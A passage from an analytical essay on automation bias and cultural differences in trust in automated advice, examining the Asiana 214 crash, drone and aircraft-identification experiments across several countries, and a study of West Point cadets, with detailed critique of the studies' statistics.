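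2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold the airplane's speed, into a mode that doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
3. At 500 feet the speed was correct, but the engines were still idling and the airplane was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing and climbed away, a maneuver called a go-around. They carried on.
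4. At about 200 feet they realized that they were too low and too slow. They started a go-around below 100 feet, when the airplane could no longer climb away.

The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014). *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), citing two of the investigators, reports that the pilot flying believed the autothrottle would always keep the airplane above a minimum safe speed. The autothrottle had this feature, but not in the mode it was in. The pilot took at least 24 seconds to notice the low speed, and the instructor beside him took about 17.

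In the terms used for AI systems, this was under-scrutiny, not the acceptance of a wrong output. The display showed the speed throughout, but the crew didn't check it often enough because they thought a machine was controlling it. A pilot who dislikes automation could make the same mistake if he had the same false belief about how it works.

The NTSB traced that belief to complicated systems that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained badly. Asiana also told pilots to use automation as fully as possible and didn't encourage them to fly by hand. The NTSB thought that with more practice at hand-flying the 777, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. Its explanation doesn't involve warm feelings toward machines, in Korea or elsewhere. William Bramble, one of the investigators, said the underlying problem, that people check automated values less when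 their manual workload rises, is pervasive.

### Deference to a person and deference to a machine

The pilot flying Asiana 214 was an experienced captain still training on the 777, with his instructor beside him. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Crossing Cultures*, the NTSB said in its full report that the trainee's "deference to authority likely played some role" in his failure to start a go-around. The trainee told investigators that such decisions belong to the higher-ranking person. "That is our culture", he said, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

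This was deference to an instructor, and it can't explain why the instructor also missed the low speed. It probably caused less delay than the failure to monitor. If the airplane was sinking at 700 to 1,200 feet a minute, it fell from 200 feet to 100 in about 5 to 9 seconds, while the low speed went unnoticed for 17 to 24 seconds. Deference may also have discouraged an earlier go-around at 500 feet, but by then the autothrottle had already stopped controlling the speed. Neither deference nor culture appears in the NTSB's statement of the probable cause and contributing factors.

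Even the hesitation has other explanations. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for calling a go-around, and the investigators suggested that Asiana's inconsistent policies may have caused the confusion. The trainee was also afraid of failing a training flight. Wings Magazine's *San Francisco crash highlights cockpit culture flaws* reports that the first officer did raise concerns about the rapid descent four times. The two captains, who outranked him, did not reply.

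Reluctance to overrule a captain is not unique to Korea either. A Flight Safety Foundation survey found that when crews continued an approach that should have ended in a go-around, the pilot flying was more often a first officer. It attributes this to first officers' weaker position in the cockpit hierarchy.

Other accidents show that the problems can occur separately. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 people died. The human factors consultant Ron Frey, whom Werfelman quotes, blames a Colombian reluctance to question authority, in this case the air traffic controllers. Even if Frey is right, automation had nothing to do with the crash. In the crash of a plane flown by the American cargo airline Atlas Air, the first officer accidentally switched on the automatic go-around mode and then forced the nose sharply down. Plane & Pilot's *NTSB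 Cites Disturbing Cause Of Fatal Atlas Air Crash* reports that the NTSB also faulted the captain for failing to monitor the flight path and take control. The captain was the senior pilot, so deference to a superior doesn't explain his inaction.

Researchers cannot separate the effect of national culture from other influences by studying a single crash. The pilots in the Asiana cockpit shared a nationality, but also an employer, a training program and a policy on automation. Investigators can establish what a crew did and often what they believed, but showing that a culture makes such accidents more likely requires accident rates per flight for many airlines in many countries.

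If an airline tells its pilots to use automation whenever possible, a pilot who leaves it on may trust the computer or may only be obeying the airline. The Hong Kong results fit obedience at least as well as trust, because Asian pilots differed most from Western ones in what they thought the company wanted. A simulator experiment could distinguish the two by giving every crew the same automation fault and telling only half of them that the airline expects them to leave the automation on. If national differences in catching the fault appear mainly among the crews told this, the pilots are deferring to their employer.

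## The drone-control experiment in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Laboratory experiments can test whether people from different countries take advice from the same machine. Early ones used robots, and their results conflict. In 2009, Patrick Rau and colleagues compared 16 Chinese and 16 German participants and found that the Chinese were more willing to accept a robot's recommendations, although the groups didn't differ significantly when the robot stated its advice explicitly. Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010), in *When in Rome*, tested 320 Chinese and American participants. Both groups changed their decisions more often when the robot used their own culture's usual communication style, which was implicit for the Chinese and explicit for the Americans. But the Chinese also had more negative attitudes toward robots and, as a result, relied less on the robot's advice. Lim, Rooksby and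 Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots, including these two, and warn that low statistical power and inconsistent methods make the findings hard to generalize. The 2009 experiment, with 16 people per country, could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

The previous results don't separate good advice from bad, so they can't show when following a robot was a mistake. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) used a machine that was wrong at a known rate. The participants were the same 360 students whose cultural values didn't match Hofstede's national scores, 120 each from the University of Pittsburgh, National Chengchi University in Taiwan and Özyeğin University in Turkey. They filled in a trust questionnaire before the task, so the experiment has data on country,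 attitude, reliance and error for the same people.

### The task

After 20 minutes of training, each student supervised five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions. When a drone reached its destination, a blurry picture appeared, and the student had to decide whether it contained a particular target. The student clicked "Hit" to attack the target or "Safe" to end the attack. Before deciding, the student could click "Check" to get a sharper picture after a three-second wait. After each decision, a message showed whether it was correct. Students also had to steer the drones away from each other and from hazard areas. The drones flew twice as fast in one session as in the other.

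An automated target finder helped with the pictures by coloring the border. Red meant that a target was likely, yellow that there might be one, and green that there probably wasn't. With red and yellow, it also drew a box around the suspected target. Red and green signals were right 80% of the time for everyone. Yellow signals were right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% for the other half. If the three colors came up equally often, the better version of the finder was right 80% of the time overall, and the worse one

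(80 + 20 + 80) ÷ 3 = 60%

Chien and colleagues told the students only that the automation was fairly, but not perfectly, reliable. A student with the worse version could still score 80% by learning to treat every yellow warning as a false alarm while following the other two colors. Following all three colors with the better version would give the same score.

### The trust scale and the predictions

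Chien and colleagues developed their own trust questionnaire because researchers had built the existing ones with mostly American samples. It comes in English, Chinese and Turkish, and has two parts with nine statements each, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The general part measures trust in automation before the task. Three of its statements concern performance (whether automation improves one's work), three process (whether it provides good and sufficient information), and three task context (whether it helps with heavy workloads, effort and risk). The specific part covers the aid students had just used, and they answered it after each session. Chien and colleagues validated the general part with 773 people and the specific part with 1,673 sets of answers.

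They report that the same three constructs worked in all three countries, which suggests that the questionnaire has the same structure in each. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, and they report no test of that in either of their two main papers on the experiment. This matters because Turkey's low score for general trust comes almost entirely from the process statements. The Turkish students averaged 3.07 on these, compared with 3.82 for the Taiwanese and 4.02 for the Americans. Without the process statements, the averages for general trust would be 3.52 for the United States, 3.36 for Turkey and 3.32 for Taiwan. If the Turkish translations of three statements about information quality were slightly harder to agree with, that alone could have put Turkey last.

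It is also unclear what the students thought they were rating. The general trust statements printed with the 2018 paper are about smartphones ("Using a smart phone will improve my output quality"), but those in a companion paper are about "a decision aid". Both papers report the same statistical results for general trust, so the scores evidently come from the same answers. If the students were rating smartphones, their scores are a poor guide to their attitudes toward military drone software.

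Most of the ten predictions came from the theory of dignity, face and honor cultures. Chien and colleagues expected the Americans to start with the most trust, since people in dignity cultures tend to trust strangers. They expected the Taiwanese, from a face culture, to keep relying on an unreliable machine if they saw it as an authority, and to regain trust fastest after a failure. They expected the Turkish students, from an honor culture, to be slow to trust, the slowest to forgive an error, and more vigilant than the Americans.

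Hofstede's published scores cast some doubt on the prediction about authority. Chien and colleagues derive it from high power distance in face cultures, but Turkey scores higher on power distance (66) than Taiwan (58), so the same argument should apply at least as strongly to the Turkish students. The students' own answers do support singling out the Taiwanese, who scored highest on power distance in Chien and colleagues' earlier paper on cultural values.

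### The least trusting students checked least

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust before the task (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Checks per decision | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| *After the target finder's first failure:* | | | |
| Followed the finder | 56% | 65% | 62% |
| Overreliance (followed it and was wrong) | 33% | 34% | 45% |
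| Appropriate reliance | 53% | 55% | 39% |
| Underreliance (rejected it and was wrong) | 11% | 11% | 15% |

The Turkish students had the least trust in automation, checked the target finder least and followed most of its errors after the first failure. This contradicts the usual assumption that people who trust automation more check it less and follow more of its errors. Chien and colleagues note that an earlier study had interpreted a lack of checking as a sign of trust.

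The Turkish students' general trust was about three quarters of a standard deviation lower than the Americans'. If attitude affected reliance as strongly as assumed in the earlier calculation of how national gaps shrink, the Turkish students would have followed about 4 percentage points fewer of the wrong outputs than the Americans. They followed more, so something else must have outweighed any such effect.

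The Turkish students also rated the target finder itself lower than the Americans did, whichever version they used. But they rated it after a session in which they had made more mistakes and received a message about each one. Their low trust could therefore have been either a cause or an effect of their poor results.

Trust was also higher in the faster session among the Taiwanese and Turkish students, though not among the Americans. An earlier report on the experiment, *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), suggests that students may have been too busy to scrutinize the target finder's suggestions. The 2018 paper instead suggests that faster drones reached more targets and so gave students more feedback. Either way, a ten-minute session can change trust in a particular aid, whereas general trust is supposed to be a lasting attitude.

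Chien and colleagues say in their abstract that the results are consistent with their ten cultural hypotheses, but they reject three of them in their discussion. The Turkish students were not more vigilant than the Americans and did not use the finder less after a failure, and the worse finder did not particularly lower Taiwanese students' trust in its purpose. The experiment did not properly test some of the other hypotheses. For example, one predicted how face cultures would respond if an organization encouraged people to use automation, and they count it as partly supported although the experiment did not vary encouragement.

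### Equal readiness, worse judgment

Chien and colleagues attribute the Turkish results to the low scores on process. They suggest that people in honor cultures have little faith in institutions and therefore in how a system works, so the Turkish students used the warnings less and relied more on their own abilities. They recommend training that explains the system.

The low process scores fit this account, but the students' decisions fit it less well. Over the whole experiment, students in the three countries agreed with the target finder's red and yellow signals about equally often, whereas the Turkish students should have agreed less often if they had relied more on themselves. The Turkish students accepted fewer of the correct boxes than the other two groups and rejected fewer of the false alarms than the Americans, so they were worse at telling the finder's right outputs from its wrong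 ones. Chien and colleagues reach the same conclusion elsewhere in their discussion, where they write that the Turkish students complied with the automation no less than the others but used it less effectively.

The figures for decisions after the first failure appear to show a much larger difference, but they are difficult to interpret. They are shares of all such decisions, while the overreliance rate is the share of *wrong outputs* that people follow. The published numbers allow a conversion. Among the Turkish students, 62% followed the finder, including 45% who were wrong to do so. The other 38% rejected it, 15% wrongly and therefore 23% rightly. The finder must then have been wrong in 45 + 23 = 68% of these cases, and the overreliance rate was

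45 ÷ 68 = 66%

The same calculation gives 59% for the Taiwanese and 50% for the Americans. The Turkish rate is still the highest, but the Taiwanese rate is now a little closer to it than to the American one.

The conversion also implies that the finder was wrong in 58% to 68% of these cases, although Chien and colleagues designed it to be wrong only 20% or 40% of the time. Students in every country got only 39% to 55% of these decisions right, compared with 76% to 82% in the experiment as a whole. Perhaps the analysis included some of the failures themselves. Chien and colleagues call the extra overreliance surprising but don't explain it, so the results for whole sessions are safer evidence.

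Less checking could have made the Turkish students worse at recognizing errors, but it can't explain the whole difference in accuracy. The Americans made about 6 more checks per 100 decisions than the Turkish students and got about 6 more decisions right. To explain that difference, every extra check would have had to turn a wrong decision into a right one. Even if each check raised the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 95%, the extra checks would have added only about 2 correct decisions per 100.

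The difference in checking between countries also depended on the version of the finder. With the better version, the Taiwanese students made 0.55 checks per decision, the Americans 0.47 and the Turkish students 0.41. With the worse version, the figures were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.43, and the countries did not differ significantly. The Taiwanese students therefore checked less when the finder was less reliable, while the other two groups checked slightly more. The evidence that the Turkish students checked too little comes mainly from the better version, which needed less checking.

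The effect of following wrong outputs on the Turkish students' scores also depended on the version of the finder. With the worse finder, they got 75% of decisions right, much better than the 60% they would have got by following every output. With the better one, they got 78% right, slightly below the 80% they would have got that way. The Americans did better than following every output with both versions, getting 80% right with the worse finder and 84% with the better one.

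### Three universities as stand-ins for three cultures

The companion paper, *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), gives a simpler possible explanation for the lower Turkish accuracy. It analyzes how well the same students steered the drones. A quarter of the students had no automated help with steering, and even among them, the Turkish students' drones spent more time dangerously close to one another. The difference was only just statistically significant, but trust in a steering aid can't explain it because these students didn't have one.

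The Turkish students may have had less practice with computers. They reported using one for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. After 20 minutes of training, they had to watch a map, reroute drones with a mouse and judge pictures in a separate window. Someone still struggling with the controls has less time to check a picture and may find the software less satisfactory, and so would check less, make more mistakes and trust the software less. Inexperience wouldn't explain the students' low general trust, which they reported before the task, unless it had already made them less satisfied with technology.

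The students also studied different fields, information science in Pittsburgh and business at the other two universities. This is less likely to explain the Turkish results, because the Taiwanese business students did almost as well as the Americans. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out differences between student populations that have nothing to do with national culture. Recruiting at several universities per country would help, as would letting every student practice until they reached the same accuracy without the aid.

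The reversal is also weak evidence of a general pattern because it comes from only three countries. The order for trust is the United States, Taiwan, Turkey, while the order for checking is Taiwan, the United States, Turkey. Only Turkey has the same place in both, and even if trust and checking were unrelated, the same country would come last on both one time in three.

### Sessions counted as people

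The statistical tests make the national differences look more certain than they are. For most comparisons between countries, Chien and colleagues report 672 error degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation. The experiment had only 360 participants, but each completed two sessions, which gives 720 observations. Subtracting one for each of the 48 combinations of country, finder version, steering aid and drone speed leaves 672. Chien and colleagues therefore seem to have treated each person's two sessions as if they came from different people.

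How much this matters depends on how similar each person's two sessions were. If scores in the two sessions correlate at *r*, the test statistic for a difference between countries is too large by a factor of about 1 + *r*, so it would be doubled if everyone behaved identically in both. The overall differences between countries in checking, accuracy and overreliance would remain significant even if their test statistics were halved. The difference in checking between the American and Turkish students is less certain. Its reported p-value of 0.018 would rise above the usual threshold of 0.05 if the two sessions correlated at more than about 0.3, and people's checking habits are probably at least that stable over twenty minutes. The difference in checking between the Taiwanese and Turkish students is more robust.

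The effects of country are also small. Chien and colleagues measure effects with η² (eta squared), roughly the share of the variation in a result that is associated with a given factor. Country accounts for 0.3% of the variation in overall agreement with red and yellow signals, 1.7% in rejecting false alarms, 4.6% in accepting correct boxes and 6.0% in accuracy. The finder's reliability appears to matter far more, accounting for 77% of the variation in overall agreement and 95% in accepting correct boxes.

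Much of this contrast comes from the scoring, however. Chien and colleagues calculated acceptance of correct boxes by dividing the number of acceptances by *all* the pictures, including those where the finder was wrong. Suppose a student always accepts 90% of correct boxes. If red and yellow come up equally often, 80% of their boxes are correct in the better version and 50% in the worse one, so the student's score is

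0.9 × 0.8 = 72% with the better version

0.9 × 0.5 = 45% with the worse version

The score falls by 27 points, although the student's behavior hasn't changed, because the worse version provides fewer correct boxes to accept. Overall agreement has a milder form of the same problem, since anyone who can tell right boxes from wrong ones will agree less often with a finder that is wrong more often.

Accuracy gives a fairer comparison of reliability and country, because a student can be right whether or not the finder is. The finder's reliability accounts for 2.1% of the variation in accuracy, less than the 6.0% associated with country. It also accounts for a little under 3% of the variation in students' trust in the finder. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reliability matters far more than nationality, and both leave most of the differences between students unexplained.

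### The path planner

The 2020 paper covers the steering half of the experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. Software predicted when two drones would come too close. One group of students saw the danger marked on the map and had to reroute the drones themselves. A second group could click a button to accept a new path from an automatic planner, without seeing the path or the reason for it. A third group had both the markings and the planner, and a fourth had no help. Each group included 30 of the 120 students from each country.

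The Taiwanese participants accepted unexplained paths 11.25 times on average, compared with 5.47 in the American and Turkish groups. When the map also showed the danger, the averages rose to 14.67 and 13.18, and acceptance no longer differed significantly between countries. The Turkish students accepted about three times as many paths when the danger was marked.

Chien and colleagues interpret the Taiwanese students' acceptance of unexplained paths as automation bias, which they had predicted from deference to authority in face cultures. In this task, though, accepting advice readily was mostly an advantage. The software's warnings were right 90% of the time and the planner's paths were always safe, so a student who accepted everything would have avoided all the collisions and made only a few unnecessary detours. The Americans and the Turkish students made the larger mistake by rejecting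 so much good advice. The same deference could do harm with a worse planner, but this experiment didn't include one.

The Turkish students thus relied too little on the planner but followed more of the target finder's errors than the Americans did. They may have had difficulty judging when an aid was right, which would also explain why they benefited so much from seeing the reason for a new path. A general national tendency to rely on machines, or to avoid them, can't produce both results.

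The experiment also tested whether trust and reliance go together among individuals, which the comparison of national averages does not. Across all three countries, the more students trusted the software, the more of its unexplained paths they accepted, with a correlation of 0.30. When the map showed the danger, the correlation fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant. Chien and colleagues conclude that trust matters mainly when people can't see for themselves why a machine recommends something.

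For unexplained paths, the correlation was 0.44 among the Turkish students, 0.27 among the Americans and 0.17 among the Taiwanese, where it wasn't significant. Chien and colleagues conclude that trust had a strong influence in Turkey and none in Taiwan. But each figure comes from only 30 people with two sessions each, and even the difference between 0.44 and 0.17 could be due to chance. The students also rated their trust only after using the planner, so accepting good paths may have raised their trust.

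These correlations concern the planning software, and Chien and colleagues don't report whether less trusting individuals also checked the target finder less. On the available evidence, lower trust goes with greater reliance only in comparisons between countries. Among the Turkish students, those who trusted the planning software more accepted more of its advice.

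## The nine-country aircraft-identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, covers a much larger and more varied group than the drone experiment, which had one university in each of three countries. The sample is 9,016 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It is representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where it represents only those in cities. The survey took place in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

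Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know who follows an AI's advice in military settings. They asked participants to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, a task that fairly junior military personnel might do.

### One round of the task

Participants first learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, which went like this:

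1. A picture of an aircraft appears with some features obscured, and the participant has 10 or 7 seconds to identify it as friendly or enemy. In the last five rounds, one of the three features is completely hidden.
2. A teammate gives a verdict. The teammate is either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the message describes it either as extensively tested and trained for the job or as still in testing and training.
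3. The screen repeats the participant's first answer, and the participant confirms or changes it.

In one round out of nine, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. An AI described as extensively tested was no more accurate than one described as still in training. Participants had little chance to discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

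### Why switching is not the same as overreliance

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates the advice's influence, because half of it agreed with their initial answer. If they switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46% of disagreements (23 ÷ 50).

Horowitz and Kahn's main analyses count switches to wrong advice together with switches that corrected a mistake, though only the first kind is overreliance. They describe frequent switchers as showing automation bias and infrequent ones as averse to algorithms, but how often people switch shows how readily they take advice rather than how often it misleads them.

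How much harm such readiness does depends on how good people are without advice. Suppose that someone's first answer is right with probability *a*, and that they give way in a share *s* of disagreements without being able to tell good advice from bad. When the advice is wrong, they lose *a* × *s* right answers per round, and when it is right they gain (1 − *a*) × *s*. Each happens half the time, so their accuracy changes by

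½ × *s* × (1 − 2*a*)

The average participant identified 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. At that accuracy, switching answers in 46% of disagreements lowers the score by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 12 points for someone who is right 77% of the time. Most participants therefore risked little accuracy by switching, and doing so was sensible if they believed the message about extensive testing.

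In one appendix analysis, Horowitz and Kahn calculate how often people improved their answer when an algorithm's advice led them to change it. Among people who had done poorly during practice, this share rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that those with more background chose better moments to switch. But the analysis leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it can't show what share of wrong outputs people followed.

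The advice also had about the same effect whether it came from a machine or a person. The first of Horowitz and Kahn's regressions appears to show that AI advice raised switching by 4.5 percentage points. But that regression seems to count the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, as rounds in which people chose not to. If AI and human advice were equally persuasive, the average for all rounds without AI advice would be

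(4 × 23% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 5 = 18.4%

because four in five of those rounds had human advice. The difference from 23% is 4.6 points, almost exactly the effect in the regression. Comparing only rounds with advice, participants switched most often for a well-tested human, but preferred an AI to a human when either was still in training.

### Background in AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

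The researchers measured respondents' background in AI with an index from 0 to 1. Two fifths of the index is familiarity, meaning whether respondents had heard or read about AI. Another two fifths is experience with programming and with using applications they recognized as AI. The remaining fifth is a two-question quiz so difficult that only 25 people got full marks.

The predicted rate of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The curve for familiarity alone peaked higher, rising from 19% to 29% before falling to 22%.

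The fall on the right of the curve is less secure than the rise on the left. In the regression behind these predictions, background *B* changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by

1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

This expression is largest when *B* is 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for at least that share, more background went with more switching in the model. The averages without adjustment for country or personal characteristics peak at a lower score, near the typical score of about 0.2.

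The 16% at the far end also seems to apply to none of the participants. The formula gives 16% when *B* is 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score, the formula gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background.

Overconfidence may not be the reason for the rise, either. Horowitz and Kahn didn't compare how well people thought they understood AI with how well they actually understood it. Some participants probably clicked through the survey without paying much attention. They would tend to keep their first answers and report little exposure to AI, which would lower switching at the bottom of the scale even if knowledge had no effect. A programmer and a person who has only read about AI in the news can also get the same score on the index, although only the programmer has seen how such a system fails.

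### Attitudes toward AI

After the ten rounds, participants rated seven statements about AI, four favorable (for example, that AI is exciting) and three unfavorable (for example, that it is sinister). Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with more positive attitudes were more likely to act on an AI's recommendation. They add that the description of the AI mattered more to these people. Participants with above-average trust switched clearly more often when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in training.

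Horowitz and Kahn's regressions may contradict their conclusion. The coefficient on "normalized AI sentiment" is negative in all four models that include it, ranging from −0.20 to −0.35, although only the −0.35 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The preprint doesn't specify whether a high score is favorable or unfavorable to AI. High scores are almost certainly favorable on the trust index built from the same seven statements, because the average is 16 out of 28, slightly above the midpoint, and participants were positive about AI on balance, with 73% agreeing that it has many beneficial applications and 36% finding it sinister. If AI sentiment is the same index rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people who liked AI more switched slightly less, after adjusting for their background and other characteristics. If Horowitz and Kahn reversed the scale, the coefficients agree with their conclusion.

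The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the effect is tiny in both. One standard deviation of the trust index is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the largest coefficient gives a change in log-odds of 0.05, and at a switching rate of 23% that is

0.05 × 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.009

or about 1 percentage point. Two countries half a standard deviation apart in attitude would then differ by half a point in how often people switch, up or down. This is well below the 2.5 points in the earlier calculation of how national gaps shrink, though that figure was for following wrong outputs and this one is for switching after any advice.

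Beck and colleagues found a much clearer relation in their emissions-checking task, where people who favored AI missed more of its errors. Participants in that task could compare the AI's figures with the company's report, whereas people looking at a half-hidden aircraft for a few seconds had nothing else to consult. Attitude may affect how hard people look for mistakes more than whether they yield to a second opinion. If so, its effect would barely show in the aircraft task.

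### What nine countries can show

A study in nine countries sounds ideal for finding out whether people in some of them rely on AI more than others. Horowitz and Kahn designed their main analyses for a different purpose. Each model has the form

tendency to switch = country constant + *b* × background + other personal characteristics

Each country has its own constant, measured relative to the United States. It captures the effect of everything that a country's participants share, including their language, their survey company and any national habit of relying on machines, so the coefficient *b* comes from comparing people within the same country. If everyone in China switched 10 points more often, the Chinese constant would rise and *b* would stay the same.

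This is a good way to study individuals, and it makes the background curve more convincing because differences between national averages can't have produced it. But it also removes those differences from the results. The preprint doesn't include the country constants or each country's switching rate, so it gives no ranking of countries by reliance.

A researcher could use those rates to compare behavior with attitudes measured at about the same time. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) describes an Ipsos poll of 19,504 adults in 28 countries. The University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023) profiles seven of the nine countries, all but Russia and Sweden. In Australia, for example, 34% of people were willing to trust AI.

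Even so, seven countries would give a weak test. A correlation across seven points has to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant, and China is much more enthusiastic about AI than the other six, so the result would depend largely on one country. YouGov also ran the survey in the United States and Russia, while Delta Poll ran it in the other seven of the nine countries, so a gap between the United States and Japan, for example, could partly reflect who joins each company's panel.

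A researcher could still use the original data to answer the better question of whether any national differences lie in how readily people follow advice or in how well they tell good advice from bad. Each participant had around nine rounds with advice, half of it wrong, so the researcher could calculate for each country how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice and how often they abandoned a wrong answer after right advice.

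### West Point cadets

According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), a team from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy at West Point later gave the aircraft task to 236 of the academy's cadets. The team compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The comparison matters to armed forces because some governments' declarations on military AI call for training against automation bias.

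Defense One describes the aid as a chatbot, but it was the same one-line verdict as before.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average score for background in AI (0–1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average score for trust in AI (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Automation bias, as reported | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Algorithm aversion, as reported | 45.1% | 44.4% |

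The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. They counted it when a participant changed a correct answer because the AI disagreed.

The reported percentages look low because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The public's percentages are based on 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected if 702 people each completed five easier rounds and four ninths of those rounds had AI advice. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice should roughly double the percentages. The researchers' regression, which is restricted to those rounds, predicts that the public switched to the AI's wrong answer 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

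That comparison still understates the cadets' advantage. A participant can abandon a right answer only after giving one, and the cadets gave more of them. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 414 rounds for the public and 199 for the cadets. The public gave way in 143 of them and the cadets in 20, which is

143 ÷ 414 = 35% for the public

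20 ÷ 199 = 10% for the cadets

These figures are rough because the time limit may have lowered everyone's accuracy and the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors. But a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to accept. The researchers define it as failing to follow correct advice, and conclude that cadets do this as often as the public. If the AI was right in half the rounds, a rate of 45% of all rounds means that people failed to switch in about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Most of these cases can't have been rejections of the advice. The cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, so correct advice usually agreed with their first answer, and they were right to keep it. The 45% therefore seems to include many cases where people agreed with the AI from the start. It doesn't show whether the cadets' resistance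 to bad advice made them too resistant to good advice.

### Training, selection or something else

The researchers suggest that education at West Point may have made the cadets better judges of AI advice, though they say their study can't establish the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that training could reduce automation bias in military personnel, but cautioned that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

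The cadets scored much higher on knowledge of AI, as one would expect from such training, but that doesn't explain why they followed wrong advice less often. When the researchers adjusted for background in AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, the cadets still had about 0.4 times the odds of following wrong advice, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. Background in AI made no detectable difference in this model. If the training helped, it probably did so in some other way, such as by teaching cadets to make decisions under pressure or to look for evidence that a system has been tested.

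The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an aid described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. The researchers take this attention to evidence as a sign of well-calibrated confidence. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but the two aids were equally accurate, so the experiment can't show that responding this way would lead to better decisions.

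Skill at identifying aircraft is at least as plausible an explanation as training about AI. Unlike people who are guessing, people who can see that the wing tips match have good reason to ignore advice to the contrary. Adjusting for practice scores doesn't remove this difference in skill, because five pictures are a poor measure of it. The comparison group's scores varied only slightly more than if everyone had been guessing, which implies that about three quarters of the variation was luck. The cadets may also have tried harder than members of an online panel, since identifying hostile aircraft is close to their future job.

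Selection could produce the same pattern without any training. West Point chooses its students, and 59% of the cadets had studied science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. Testing cadets when they arrive and again after instruction would help separate the effects of selection and training, especially if the academy randomly chose who took the AI course first.

Nationality is also a confound, because the cadets attend an American academy and the comparison group comes from nine countries. Comparing the cadets with only the Americans in that group would be fairer, but if every country contributed equally, there are only about 78 Americans, who together had fewer than 90 rounds in which the advice was wrong.

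The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after everyone else. The researchers argue that this matters little because recognizing a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but the study is about the second. By 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make things up, which alone could make them slower to abandon a right answer. The researchers attribute part of the cadets' greater background in AI to the spread of such tools since 2022.

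The cadets' trust score was slightly higher than the public's, so a less favorable overall attitude toward AI doesn't explain why they were more resistant to wrong advice. Among all participants, those one standard deviation more favorable to AI had about 1.07 times the odds of following wrong advice, with a confidence interval from about 0.86 to 1.35. At least for this task, that interval rules out a difference close to the 3.5-fold one in Shaw and Nave's chatbot puzzles.

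The overall score hides a large disagreement between the public and the cadets about whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who thought it was outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed led by 7 points. The cadets were also more likely to call AI exciting, which brought their average back up. A belief about accuracy bears directly on whether to defer to a machine, but excitement about the technology doesn't, so a scale that combines them can miss important differences in beliefs about accuracy.

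## Chatbot conversations, advice and drafts compared across countries

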